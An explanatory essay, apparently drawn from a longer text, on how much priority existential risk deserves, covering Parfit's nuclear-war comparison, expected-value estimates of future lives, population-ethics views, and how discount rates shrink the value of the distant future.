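# How much priority existential risk deserves: future generations, discounting and probability

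## What existential risk is and how its priority is calculated

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Standard examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics and asteroid impacts. Philosophers disagree about how much effort such risks deserve compared with poverty, disease and other present harms. Some hold that even a very small cut in the chance of extinction is worth more than almost anything else the same money could buy. Others think extinction would be terrible for the same reasons as any disaster that killed billions of people, and that it deserves no special priority. They disagree partly about facts, such as how long humanity would otherwise last, and partly about ethics, such as whether it is a loss if people who could have lived are never born.

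Much of the modern debate starts from a comparison in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), by the British philosopher Derek Parfit. He asked readers to consider three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Peace is the best and the death of everyone the worst, but Parfit asked which step is greater, from peace to the 99% war or from the 99% war to the total war. With eight billion people alive, the 99% war would kill about 7.9 billion, and the total war would kill 80 million more. If deaths are what matter, the first step is by far the greater. Parfit expected most people to see it that way, but he thought the second step was "very much greater".

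His reason was the length of the future. The Earth will stay habitable for perhaps another billion years, and civilization is only a few thousand years old. If that billion years were a single day, five thousand years of civilization would take up less than half a second. A war that killed everyone would eliminate that future, which the survivors of a war that killed 99% of people could still have.

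Parfit thought two different groups would agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by the sum of happiness, would point to all the happiness that extinction would prevent. Others see little value in a mere sum of happiness, and care about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world. They would say that the highest achievements in these areas probably lie in future centuries. In *High Risk, Low Reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad retells the comparison and adds another loss, the projects that people have begun and nobody will finish.

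Parfit was right that most people see the step from near-extinction to extinction as the smaller one. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) gave British and American adults a version of his comparison, changing the share killed from 99% to 80% so that recovery would seem plausible. Of those who ranked the three outcomes in the expected order, only 23% in Britain and 19% in the United States thought the step to extinction was the bigger one. The share rose to 50% in another British group that was reminded that survivors could go on to a long future, and to 77% when that future was stipulated to be free of war, crime and sadness. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate deaths and neglect what comes afterwards. That reasonably explains the rise from 23% to 50%, but half of the reminded group still disagreed with Parfit, and the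 same reminder raised the American share only to 39%. Inattention therefore probably explains some, but not all, of the public's disagreement with Parfit.

### Extinction and other permanent losses

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who gave existential risks their name, sorted risks in *Existential Risks* (2002) by how many people they threaten and by whether the victims could recover (endurable) or not (terminal). A car theft is personal and endurable, while a fatal car crash is personal and terminal. A recession in one country is local and endurable, and genocide is local and terminal. The thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal. A world war fought with conventional weapons would be horrible but not existential, because humanity could eventually recover.

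Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, kept the core of that definition and divided existential risks into four classes. He defined the classes in terms of "technological maturity", a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible.

- Human extinction: humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches maturity, for instance because civilization collapses and never recovers.
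- Flawed realization: humanity reaches maturity in a way that irreversibly wastes most of what the future could have held. In one of Bostrom's examples, machines without consciousness take the place of people, and a rich and capable civilization has nobody in it to enjoy anything.
- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later loses them for good.

Existential catastrophe and extinction are different. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, lists existential catastrophes that leave human beings alive, including a permanent world totalitarian regime. Extinction can also happen without an existential catastrophe. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean intelligent life that originated on Earth, so if *Homo sapiens* gradually turned into another species with good lives, that need not be a catastrophe. He also does not count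 it as one if humanity dies out at the far end of the universe's history, having realized a reasonably large part of its potential.

The wider definition is harder to apply because whether humanity has wasted its potential depends on what one thinks worth achieving, and people with different values will classify the same future differently. Extinction is a matter of fact and the loss is easy to describe, which may be one reason why most of the worked calculations are about it.

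### Expected value and the basic calculation

Nobody can know that a given policy will prevent extinction, so this uncertainty is usually handled by calculating expected value. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) defines an action's expected value as the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a health agency can pay for either a clinic that will certainly save 10 people or a vaccine project that has a 1 in 5 chance of saving 100 people and will otherwise save nobody. The clinic's expected value is 10 lives, and the vaccine project's is 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 0 = 20 lives. An agency that goes by expected value funds the vaccine project, even though it will probably fail.

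Now apply this to the whole future. Let p be the chance of an existential catastrophe and V the value of the future if none happens, and count the future after a catastrophe as worth nothing. The expected value of the future is then (1 − p) × V. An action that lowers p by some amount Δp raises the expected value by

value of the action = Δp × V

or, in words, the cut in the probability of catastrophe multiplied by the value that catastrophe would destroy. The original level of risk has dropped out. Cutting the risk from 20% to 19% is worth exactly as much as cutting it from 2% to 1%, provided that V is the same in both cases. (That proviso carries a lot of weight, because V depends on the dangers humanity will meet later, and Thorstad's models are about exactly this.)

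What makes the result so striking is the size of V. Bostrom begins with a deliberately modest estimate that leaves out space settlement and digital minds. If a billion people can live on Earth sustainably for a billion years, that makes 10^18 years of human life. At roughly a hundred years per life, it comes to 10^16 lives, a one followed by sixteen zeros. Take an action that cuts existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point, which is 10^-8, or one chance in a hundred million. Its expected value is

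10^-8 × 10^16 = 10^8 lives

That is 100 million lives, from a change in the odds far too small for anyone to observe. Other estimates of the future give other answers for the same cut in risk:

| Whose estimate | What it assumes | Future lives | Value of a 10^-8 cut in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greaves and MacAskill, "restricted" | Humanity stays on Earth and lasts about a million years, like a typical mammal species | 10^14 | 1 million lives |
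| Bostrom, Earth only | A billion people at a time for a billion years | 10^16 | 100 million lives |
| Greaves and MacAskill, "low" | For instance, a one-in-a-billion chance that humanity fills the Solar System | 10^18 | 10 billion lives |
| Greaves and MacAskill, "main" | Some chance of much wider space settlement or of conscious digital minds | 10^24 | 10^16 lives |

The larger figures depend on unlikely scenarios with enormous populations. When the populations of possible futures differ by many powers of ten, the largest future that a person gives any real chance will dominate the average. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge this and include the smaller estimates for readers who distrust arguments based on speculation about space settlement.

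The priority of reducing existential risk depends on its cost as well as its expected value. Greaves and MacAskill compare several ways of reducing extinction risk with insecticide-treated bednets against malaria, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They estimate the chance of human extinction from pandemics over the next hundred years at about 1 in 22,000, and they assume that spending $250 billion on health systems would reduce that chance by 1% in relative terms. This is a reduction of about 4.5 × 10^-7, or a little under 2 × 10^-16 per $100. If there would be 10^18 future lives, $100 saves about 200 people in expectation, thousands of times more than bednets. With 10^14 future lives, it saves about 0.02, slightly fewer than bednets.

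On modest estimates of the number of future lives, reducing existential risk is not always the best use of money. Greaves and MacAskill compare three uses for additional funding: detecting the remaining large asteroids, preparing for pandemics, and making advanced AI safe. With 10^14 future lives, only the AI work does better than bednets, at 100 lives per $100. It also has the least evidence behind it. The asteroid figure is based on survey costs and estimated impact rates. For AI, they judge that there is at least a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe as bad as extinction within a century, and that $1 billion of careful spending would avert at least 1% of that risk. They say that no hard quantitative evidence exists for these numbers. Reducing either number tenfold still gives 10 lives per $100, but the estimate falls close to zero if the spending would achieve almost nothing.

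The basic calculation also leaves something out. An action can change how good the future is even if no catastrophe occurs, and Δp × V ignores that. *Beyond Existential Risk* has a more general formula. Let P be the chance of avoiding catastrophe and K the value of the future if humanity does avoid it, and let P′ and K′ be the same quantities once someone has acted. The action is then worth

(P′ − P) × K + P′ × (K′ − K)

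The part before the plus sign is the basic calculation again, and the part after it is the gain or loss from making a surviving civilization's future better or worse. In the essay's example, governments can remove a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism by forming a strong world government, but its authoritarian habits would make the future 5% less valuable for as long as civilization lasts. They should refuse because they would gain 1% of K but lose 5% of it, even though someone who considered only existential risk would accept.

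Bostrom had proposed something close to that narrower policy. His rule, "maxipok", is to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He offered it as a rule of thumb for impartial altruists, and it works well enough if nearly all possible futures are either very good or close to worthless, since K then hardly varies. The Forethought essay argues that the case for this assumption is weak. If the essay is right, reducing existential risk can still matter a great deal, but even people who care mainly about the distant future have other priorities to weigh against it.

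### Discounting, longtermism and where the argument can fail

All of these sums give a life a million years from now the same weight as a life today, but economists often give later lives less weight. A discount rate is the yearly percentage by which someone marks down a benefit for coming later, and a discount factor is the weight that remains after t years. Pure time preference, written δ, is the yearly rate at which welfare counts for less only because it comes later. At that rate, the discount factor is 1/(1+δ)^t. With δ at 1%, welfare a century away has a weight of about 0.37. With δ at zero, as Bostrom assumes, every year has a weight of 1. Governments' social discount rates apply to future consumption, and they add to δ an allowance for people being richer later, usually through the Ramsey formula.

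People who accept something like Bostrom's reasoning often call themselves longtermists. *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) defines longtermism roughly as the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time, which leaves room for other priorities. Greaves and MacAskill defend a strong form that leaves much less room. It holds that impact on the far future, from about a hundred years on, is the most important feature of what people do today. They state it precisely for the most important decisions, such as how a society spends its money or how a person chooses a career. In those decisions, they claim, any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future and does most of its good there. Besides this claim about which options are best, they defend a version about what people ought to do, because someone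 can agree that an option is best but deny that anyone has a duty to choose it.

Neither form is the same as giving priority to existential risk, since there may be other ways to improve the far future. Thorstad uses the name "astronomical value thesis" for the claim that the best available ways to reduce existential risk have astronomical value. This claim is about actions, and it is much stronger than the claim that extinction would be terrible. Many people believe the weaker claim for reasons that don't depend on the arithmetic. Bostrom cites the philosopher Robert Adams, who thought that people owe some loyalty to the future of humanity as a vast shared project. Someone with that loyalty has good reason to prevent extinction, whether or not they multiply by 10^16 to calculate how much it matters.

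Even someone who finds no mistake in the multiplication can reject its result, and there are five main places to do so:

1. Unborn lives. On the total view, extra happy lives make an outcome better, whereas on the person-affecting view, failing to create a happy person is not in itself a loss.
2. Time. Later welfare may count for less than present welfare.
3. Later risk. Humanity may survive this century only to die out soon afterwards.
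4. Probability. The threats may be less likely, or harder to reduce, than the calculation assumes.
5. The decision rule. Expected value may be a bad guide when the probabilities are tiny or unknown.

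## Whether lives that never begin are a loss

Nearly all the value in the basic calculation comes from people who do not exist yet and perhaps never will. If only the eight billion people now alive count, Bostrom's one-in-a-hundred-million cut in risk is worth 10^-8 × 8 × 10^9 = 80 lives instead of 100 million. Whether future lives should count is a question in population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist.

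### The total view and the repugnant conclusion

On the total view, lives that never begin count in full. As Thornley explains in *Critical-Set Views, Biographical Identity, and the Long Term*, every life gets a welfare score, which is positive if the life is good for the person living it, negative if it is bad and zero if it is neutral. The value of a population is the sum of these scores, so three lives at 2 are better than one life at 5. Extinction therefore removes the full score of every good life that would have followed, which is as bad as taking the same amount of welfare from people who already exist.

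The same addition leads to what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that for any population of wonderful lives, a large enough population of lives barely worth living would be better. Ten billion people at a score of 100 have a total of one trillion. Two trillion people at a score of 1 have a total of two trillion, so the total view ranks them higher, even if their only pleasures are, in Parfit's phrase, muzak and potatoes. Some philosophers, including Torbjörn Tännsjö and Michael Huemer, accept this conclusion, and others take it as a reason to reject the total view. Total happiness is also an odd measure of what extinction would take away. Owen Clifton observes that a dystopia could contain more total happiness than a utopia, though only the loss of a utopian future seems terrible.

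A critical-level view avoids the repugnant conclusion by subtracting a fixed amount from each life's score before adding the scores up. If the critical level is 4, one life at 5 is worth 1 and three lives at 2 are worth −6, so the one life is better. One objection is that the subtraction also makes it better to create one person in misery at −10, which adds −14, than ten people with good lives at 2, which adds −20. A critical-range view uses every level in a range, such as 0 to 4, and counts one population as at least as good as another only if it scores at least as high on every level. If neither population does, the two are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good.

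### Person-affecting views and the asymmetry

Many people think there is reason to make people happier but no reason to create extra people because they would be happy. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be better or worse only if it is better or worse for someone, and a person who never exists misses nothing. This view fits naturally with the procreation asymmetry, which says that people ought not to create someone whose life would certainly be bad, while they may create someone whose life would certainly be good but don't have to (Thomas 2019, *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*). Jan Narveson first discussed the asymmetry in 1967, according to *On the Survival of Humanity* (Frick 2017). The usual rationale is that a person with a miserable life can complain about the decision to create them, but if a couple decides against having a child who would have been happy, nobody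 exists who could complain.

Taken strictly, that rationale implies that humanity should go extinct. In one of Thomas's cases, Adam, who stands for the present generation, can either live alone with a welfare of 10 or live at 10 alongside Eve and Cain, who have good lives, and Abel, whose life is slightly bad at −1. Only Abel has a complaint, and only about the second option. If complaints decide what should happen, Adam must stay alone, and since any long human future will contain some bad lives, humanity ought to die out. Thomas does not find this compelling, and uses the philosopher Joshua Gert's distinction between reasons that require an act and reasons that merely justify it. The fact that Eve and Cain would have good lives does not require anyone to create them, but it might justify creating all three.

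Philosophers also disagree about whether creating good new lives can justify making people who would exist anyway worse off. Suppose Adam's wellbeing would drop from 10 to 9 if he let three people with good lives come into existence. He ought to refuse on what Thomas calls a "hard" view, but may do either on a "soft" view. A generation faces a very similar choice when it considers making sacrifices to prevent extinction for its descendants' sake.

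### The non-identity problem

Parfit found a further difficulty for anyone who judges acts by whom they harm. Who is born depends on which two people have a child and when, and large policies gradually change both. A century or two after a government chooses an energy policy, the people alive may be entirely different from those who would have lived under another policy. If the chosen policy has left them with mediocre lives, they cannot say that it made them worse off, because they would not have existed without it.

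Frick compares two outcomes. In P, an existing person has a welfare of 5 and a child is born with a welfare of 3. In Q, the existing person still has a welfare of 5, but a different child is born, also with a welfare of 5. P seems plainly worse than Q, even though it is worse for nobody, since the child born in P has a good life and would not have existed in Q.

If the existing person instead has only 4 in Q, as in a similar case from Thomas, the totals are 8 for P and 9 for Q, so Q is still better on the total view. On a "narrow" person-affecting view, P is better, because only the existing person can complain about either outcome. On a "wide" view, which also compares the second child's better life with the first child's, Q is better. Frick's position is wide in this sense, because it holds that welfare matters only if somebody exists to have it, but that it doesn't matter who.

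These views differ most visibly in how they judge two ways humanity might end. In the first, everyone freely stops having children and the last people live out good lives. In the second, a war kills everyone.

| View | Painless extinction | Violent extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | A vast loss, if later lives would have been good on balance | The same vast loss, plus the killing |
| Critical-level view | A vast loss if later lives would have averaged above the critical level, a gain if below | The same loss or gain, plus the killing |
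| Asymmetry, where good lives cannot justify bad ones | Better than continuing | The killing is terrible, but the end of births counts in its favour |
| Asymmetry, where good lives can justify bad ones | Permissible, and no loss | As bad as killing eight billion people, and no worse |

Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, calls positions like the one in the bottom row "equivalence views". On these views, extinction is exactly as bad as the way it comes about. On "further-loss views", such as the total view, the loss of what would have followed makes extinction worse.

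Many people will find it hard to believe that the painless extinction is no loss, and may take this as evidence against the asymmetry. Knutsson endorses the philosopher Christopher Meacham's reply that such cases bring in intuitions about the value of species, traditions and knowledge, while the asymmetry is only about the value of adding lives. That seems right, since someone can think a painless extinction would be a tragedy without counting each of the 10^16 lives that never begin as a separate loss.

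### How much of the priority remains

Every real choice about extinction involves risk, but theories of the asymmetry had mostly dealt with risk-free choices. Thomas proves that three principles together extend any theory of risk-free choices to risky ones. Suppose a person would have one welfare level if the agent acts and another if not. Under the first principle, it doesn't matter which chance event, such as a coin landing heads or tails, leads to that pair of welfare levels, as long as the probability of each pair stays the same. Under the second, it doesn't matter which people get which pairs, as long as the same number of people get each. Under the third, a choice that affects two people with identical interests should be decided the same way as a choice that affects just one of them.

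Thomas then works out a view that is both wide and hard. It compares two options by adding up

- the difference in welfare for people who exist either way,
- the difference in welfare for everyone else, as far as the numbers in the two options match, and
- the welfare of any surplus people in the larger option, but only if their lives would be bad.

Where there is risk, expected numbers and expected welfare replace the actual ones.

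Thornley uses an example to show what this implies about extinction. Someone has £1 billion to give away. Humanity has a 10% chance of dying out this century, and if it survives there will be 10^16 future people with an average welfare of 10. A gift to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works to prevent global catastrophes, would cut the risk to 9.9%. (Thornley writes 9.99%, but the sums only work with 9.9%.) On the total view, the gift raises the expected value of the future from 9 × 10^16 to 9.01 × 10^16, a gain of 10^14. On Thomas's view, the gift adds 10^13 expected people, all of them surplus, who contribute nothing because their lives would be good on average.

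On a hard person-affecting view, only the benefit to people already alive counts. With these made-up figures that benefit is large, because cutting the chance that eight billion people die by 0.1 percentage points saves eight million lives in expectation, at £125 each. Bostrom's cut of 10^-8 saves 80. The view therefore lowers the priority of preventing extinction, by a factor of about a million in Bostrom's case, but the priority can still be high if the danger is great and cheap to reduce.

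The distant future still matters on this view. People with bad lives have a complaint however late they are born, and Thomas concludes that a great many views would support reducing the number and severity of bad future lives. Many of them would also require the present generation to make sacrifices to improve future lives.

However, Thomas notes that the asymmetry strongly suggests that "ought to choose this over that" is not transitive. Suppose Adam has three options: living alone at welfare level 10, living at 9 with Eve at 10, or living at 11 with Eve at 5. On the hard view, he ought to prefer the first to the second, because Eve's good life cannot justify his loss. He ought to prefer the second to the third, because the same two people exist in both and their total welfare is 19 instead of 16. But he ought to prefer the third to the first, because he gains and Eve's life is good. Ordinary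 expected utility theory assumes that such cycles never occur, so it can't be applied here as it stands. Thomas suggests using methods that voting theorists developed for elections in which each candidate loses to some other.

Critical-level views lower the priority of extinction risk much less. With a critical level of 4, each of Thornley's future people adds 6 instead of 10, so the gift that cuts extinction risk gains 6 × 10^13, or 60% of what it gains on the total view. Thornley compares it with a gift that would raise average future welfare from 10 to 10.01 if humanity survives, which gains 9 × 10^13 on either view. This second gift therefore ranks below cutting the risk on the total view but above it on the critical-level view. On a critical range from 0 to 4, the two gifts are incommensurable. But cutting the risk still beats doing nothing at every level in the range, and a gain of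 6 × 10^13 is still vastly more than anything £1 billion could achieve for people alive today.

Where the critical level lies matters far more. If future lives averaged 3, one below the critical level, each would count as −1, and survival would make the world worse by 10^16. John Broome, who has defended a form of critical-level view, does not claim to know where the level is. Frick reports that Broome thinks the absence of so many lives must matter a great deal, for better or worse, and is inclined to think it bad, but says philosophers have a lot of work to do before they can be sure.

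Thornley wants to abandon critical levels and ranges because they make the value of an outcome depend on where one life ends and another begins. In one example, a machine replaces some of Emile's cells with those of a new person, Leah. Its settings run from 0, which changes nothing, to 1,000, which replaces all of him. Emile has a stretch of life worth 5 before he goes in, and whoever comes out has a stretch worth 4. If that makes one life, its value with a critical level of 4 is 9 − 4 = 5. If it makes two, their combined value is (5 − 4) + (4 − 4) = 1. So at some setting, replacing a few more cells cuts the value from 5 to 1. The outcome goes from better than an undisturbed life worth 8 to worse than one worth 6. On the total view, it is worth 9 at every setting.

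Defenders could phase the subtraction in gradually as the settings rise. But then, Thornley argues, the choice between creating a duplicate of Tutankhamun and creating a new person might depend on how closely the duplicate's memories and tastes match those of a pharaoh who died over three thousand years ago. Defenders could instead accept the sudden drop, since on their view the difference between one life and two matters a lot. The argument is a fair reason to move some confidence towards the total view, as Thornley recommends, but it doesn't make the repugnant conclusion easier to accept. For extinction risk, this shift in confidence matters mainly in close comparisons like the one between the two gifts.

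### Reasons for survival that do not count extra lives

The American philosopher Samuel Scheffler starts from the idea that much of what people do now depends on others coming after them. A review of his work in New Statesman (2020) gives examples. Some activities have goals that people may reach only after those who began the work are dead. Philosophy, literature, sport and religion get part of their meaning from a history that spans generations, and much education and conservation consists of handing something on. The value of all these activities depends on the expectation that people will survive and flourish long afterwards. In Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, Scheffler concludes that in one specific sense humanity's survival matters more to people than their own, because humanity's imminent end would do more than their own to destroy their ability to care about other things.

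This is a strong reason to prevent near-term extinction, and it holds even if unborn people have no claims. But it gives little reason to prolong humanity into the very distant future. A cancer researcher needs successors for some generations, but it is hard to see how the work would lose its point if humanity lasted 100,000 years instead of a billion. In *A good exit*, Handfield likewise finds the main reasons for prolonging the species in the attachments and projects of whichever generations turn out to be the last, and expects the impartial reasons eventually to favour a quicker end.

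As Fanciullo (2024) explains in *Why Prevent Human Extinction?*, Scheffler also thinks that the value of humanity itself gives people reason to extend the chain of generations, whatever they are attached to. Frick builds his whole case on this idea. He argues that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake, and that the right response to such value is to sustain what has it. Someone who values a language wants it to survive, but needn't want it to have as many speakers as possible. On this view, the painless extinction is a loss even though it is worse for nobody. Frick concedes that very bad future lives could defeat this reason to sustain humanity. The reason is also somewhat vague. Finneron-Burns (2024) notes in *‘Humanity’* that philosophers who write about extinction use that word in many ways, with no clear agreement on what it means.

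Frick explicitly takes no stand on how weighty the reason is. Suppose, generously, that humanity's survival is worth as much as the lives of everyone now alive, on top of those lives themselves. Bostrom's tiny cut in risk is then worth 160 lives instead of 80. To reach 100 million, humanity's survival would have to be worth more than a million times the lives of everyone now alive, and nothing in the idea of cherishing a valuable thing supports that figure. Frick's reason can therefore justify substantial spending on serious risks, but it can't make tiny changes in the odds worth more than almost anything else.

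In 1978, Jonathan Bennett also denied that the happiness of possible people is a reason to create them. He still felt that it would be "a shame if the story stopped soon", because humanity had begun long-term endeavours and not finished them. Bennett regarded this as a personal preference. In *Unfinished Business*, Knutzen (2023) tries to turn it into a reason that other people should accept. Humans have existed for about 300,000 years and have had modern science for only a few hundred, so their cultural development has probably barely begun. Knutzen thinks the relevant goods are ones like knowledge and beauty. Finding out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere might be a reason for humanity to continue, but ensuring that nobody goes hungry is not, even though it may be more urgent than launching another space probe.

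Unlike Scheffler's argument, Knutzen's requires progress. Scheffler's researcher could still have successors in a culture that preserved everything and discovered nothing. Knutzen's argument therefore supports survival for as long as there is something worthwhile left to finish, which might be a very long time. Masny (2025), in *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures*, doubts that Knutzen has found the right reasons, arguing that if a species' history is meaningful in the way a person's life is, the reasons to prevent extinction are substantially different. Either way, Knutzen's argument doesn't establish how many lives unfinished science is worth, and someone could accept it and still give malaria priority over extinction risk.

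Riedener (2021), in *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective*, argues on religious grounds that extinction would leave humanity's purpose unfulfilled. Thomas Aquinas held that God gave humans natural ends, including continuing the species. Humanity as a whole must have children, though no particular individual has to. If humans drove themselves extinct, they would collectively and irreversibly fail at this end and at all the others, since every other human good requires survival. Riedener adds that such an extinction would involve pride, because humanity would probably have died from a technology it wrongly believed it could control, and would have made a decision about life and death that belongs to God. Extinction would also, on this view, mean the loss of beings with a special dignity, made in God's image.

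Riedener concludes that reducing the risk of extinction is extremely important, a much stronger claim than Frick's or Bennett's. But the argument is about extinction that humans bring on themselves. It counts heavily against recklessness with nuclear weapons or engineered viruses, but applies less to asteroids, because an asteroid strike would not result from human pride. It also classes extinction as a moral failure without establishing how much present suffering people should accept to make it slightly less likely.

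### Whom extinction would wrong

Contractualism, a theory most closely associated with the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People must object on their own behalf, so a loss to nobody in particular gives no grounds for rejecting a principle. In *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2017) applies this test to four possible objections to extinction: it would prevent millions of people from being born, it would end rational life and civilization, it would cause existing people pain or death, and it would traumatize them. Only the last two pass. People who never exist have no standpoint from which to object. If they did, Finneron-Burns argues, everyone would be acting wrongly all the time, because every combination of sperm and egg is a possible person and nobody could create them all.

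Contractualism therefore implies that a war that killed everyone would be monstrously wrong because of what it did to its victims, and that an extinction that hurt and distressed nobody would wrong nobody. This supports giving the prevention of extinction the priority that preventing eight billion deaths deserves. But contractualism is a theory of wrongness, so someone could accept all of this and still think, like Frick, that the end of humanity would be terrible.

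Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, reply that contractualism itself does not rule out weighing the interests of merely possible people. If they are right, those interests can count, but the astronomical number of possible people would still not give them astronomical weight. In Scanlon's version, contractualists compare one person's objection with another's without adding them together, so 10^16 people with the same complaint do not automatically outweigh one person with a stronger one.

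In *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, Kaczmarek and Beard defend another argument, based on what we owe people who have already lived. If someone makes a great sacrifice, beyond what duty requires, because she reasonably believes it will let others achieve a greater good, those others wrong her if they fail to promote that good. A researcher who ruined her health developing a vaccine for later generations would have a complaint against the generation that let humanity die out. Finneron-Burns questions whether this amounts to a duty to make past sacrifices more worthwhile by preventing extinction. If it does, the duty depends on what people gave up and what they hoped to make possible, so a sacrifice made for the next few generations is a weak basis for a duty to secure humanity's survival for a billion years.

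## What a discount rate does to the distant future

Someone who accepts the total view can still avoid its vast sums by giving later welfare less weight. A yearly discount rate that makes little difference over a decade can reduce the weight of welfare beyond the next few centuries to almost nothing. Economists routinely use such rates to evaluate long-term policies, but their rates usually combine two separate reasons for discounting the future, only one of which has much to do with extinction.

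### The Ramsey formula

In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), the Cambridge mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey asked how much of its income a nation should save. Economists derive their standard formula for the social discount rate from his approach. A government can use this rate to work out how much a project must return later to be worth giving up consumption now.

Suppose the average person consumes $20,000 this year, and consumption per head grows at a rate g of 2% a year, to $20,400 next year. An extra dollar adds less to people's welfare as they get richer, and η (eta) is about the percentage by which that added welfare falls when consumption rises by 1%. If η is 1, an extra dollar next year adds 20,000/20,400, or about 0.98, times as much welfare as an extra dollar today.

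Now suppose the government also gives next year's welfare less weight because it comes later, with δ at 1%. That multiplies the dollar's value by another 0.99. The dollar then counts for 0.98 × 0.99 ≈ 0.97 of a dollar today, which is 3% less. For small rates the two markdowns simply add up:

social discount rate = δ + ηg

The discount rate here is 1% + 1 × 2% = 3%, so a project that costs a dollar now must return at least $1.03 next year. If η were 2, the rate would be 5%.

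The ηg part treats everyone's welfare alike. It discounts a dollar for richer people in the future because it would add less to their welfare, just as a dollar does less for a millionaire than for a beggar today. If people were going to be poorer, g would be negative and their dollars would count for more. δ discounts welfare itself. Greaves (2017), in *Discounting for Public Policy*, gives the example that with a positive δ, curing a headache in a hundred years is worth less than curing one now, even if both are equally painful and the sufferers are equally rich. Ramsey also distinguished the two. Someone who can lend money at 5% should be equally pleased with £100 now and £105 in a year, but that doesn't mean they care 5% less about next year's enjoyment.

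The ηg part has little bearing on how bad extinction would be. Tarsney (2017), in *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?*, points out that a death takes all of one person's future consumption, not a little from each of many rich people, and that people become willing to give up more to avoid an early death as they grow richer. If future people are rich, their lives will probably be better, so more is lost if they never live. The formula also takes the size of the population as given, so it cannot be used to value an outcome in which nobody is left. Only δ can reduce the value of the lives that extinction would prevent, though growth still affects the cost of preventing extinction, because a dollar spent on detecting asteroids is a smaller sacrifice for a richer generation.

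### How fast the weights fall

The discount factor 1/(1+δ)^t gives the following weights. The last column is the sum of the weights for every future year, assuming the same number of people live equally good lives each year forever.

| δ | Weight of welfare 100 years away | Weight of welfare 500 years away | Value of the whole future, in years of present welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.61 | 1,000 |
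| 1% | 0.37 | 1/145 | 100 |
| 1.5% | 0.23 | 1/1,700 | 67 |
| 3% | 0.05 | 1/2,600,000 | 33 |

The totals come from a standard result about sums in which each term is a fixed fraction of the one before:

1/(1+δ) + 1/(1+δ)^2 + 1/(1+δ)^3 + ... = 1/δ

If welfare stays constant, a discount rate of 1.5% a year makes an endless future worth only 67 years like the present one. The weight given to welfare at any date is also the share of the future's total value that comes after that date. At 1.5%, 77% of the total falls within the next century and about one part in 1,700 comes after year 500. At 0.1%, 61% comes after year 500.

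At a δ of 1.5%, Bostrom's 10^16 future lives, with a billion people alive at a time, are worth the same as 67 billion years of life today, or 670 million lives. Cutting extinction risk by one in a hundred million is then worth about 7 lives instead of 100 million. Even at 0.1%, it is worth only 100 lives. At either rate, a future of a million years is worth practically as much as one of a billion years, so most of the disagreement about how long humanity could last becomes irrelevant.

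Population growth can offset the discount rate, δ. If the population grows at a rate of n a year, each year's discounted welfare is (1+n)/(1+δ) times the previous year's, and the total comes to roughly 1/(δ − n) years of present welfare. With δ at 1.5% and n at 1%, that is 200 years, compared with 67 without growth. If n is 2%, every year counts for more than the one before, and the sum grows without limit. The same happens if welfare per person grows faster than δ.

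A positive δ therefore doesn't guarantee a modest total. But growth at a constant percentage cannot last long on the timescales this debate considers. At 1% a year, eight billion people would become about 170 trillion within a thousand years. Even if humanity spread through space in all directions at a fixed speed, the volume it occupied would grow only with the cube of time, and discounting at any constant positive δ eventually outpaces that growth.

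### Comparisons that hold at any rate

A few choices don't depend on δ. Toby Ord's *Robust Longterm Comparisons* starts from a model by the economist Charles Jones, which weighs the economic gains from advanced AI against the risk that it causes human extinction. Ord noticed that δ cancelled out of Jones's answer and worked out how far this result generalizes.

Let V be the discounted value of the future as things stand. Suppose a dangerous new technology would multiply people's welfare at every future date by k. Humanity survives its development with probability s and otherwise dies out, which leaves a future worth nothing. The expected value of going ahead is then

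s × k × V

This is better than V if s × k is greater than 1, so the break-even point is s = 1/k. A technology that doubles welfare is worth developing if the chance of extinction is below 50%. A higher δ makes V smaller but doesn't change the break-even point, because V is on both sides of the comparison and cancels. The future population and later extinction risks don't change it either, as long as the choice doesn't affect them.

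Ord finds it a little disconcerting that, by this reasoning, a tenfold improvement in life would be worth a 90% chance of extinction. He adds that the reasoning compares taking the risk only with never having the technology. If slower, more careful development can bring the same benefits at a lower risk, it is better than accepting the 90% risk.

If humanity can delay, however, δ matters again. Suppose it can double its welfare now with a 10% risk of extinction, or wait ten years and do so with a 5% risk. Going ahead now is worth 0.9 × 2V = 1.8V whatever the discount rate. The value of waiting depends on how much of V lies in the next ten years, which is 14% if δ is 1.5% and 1% if δ is 0.1%. Waiting is therefore worth 1.78V at the higher rate, slightly less than going ahead, but 1.89V at the lower rate, in which case humanity should wait.

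The choice between malaria nets and extinction risk is also outside Ord's class. Nets save lives soon, so those lives have a weight close to 1, whereas a cut in extinction risk gains a small fraction of V. Raising δ shrinks V but barely changes the value of the nets. Ord's result helps people who disagree about δ agree on which permanent changes to the future are better, but it can't be used to decide how much to spend on the future.

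### Stern against Nordhaus

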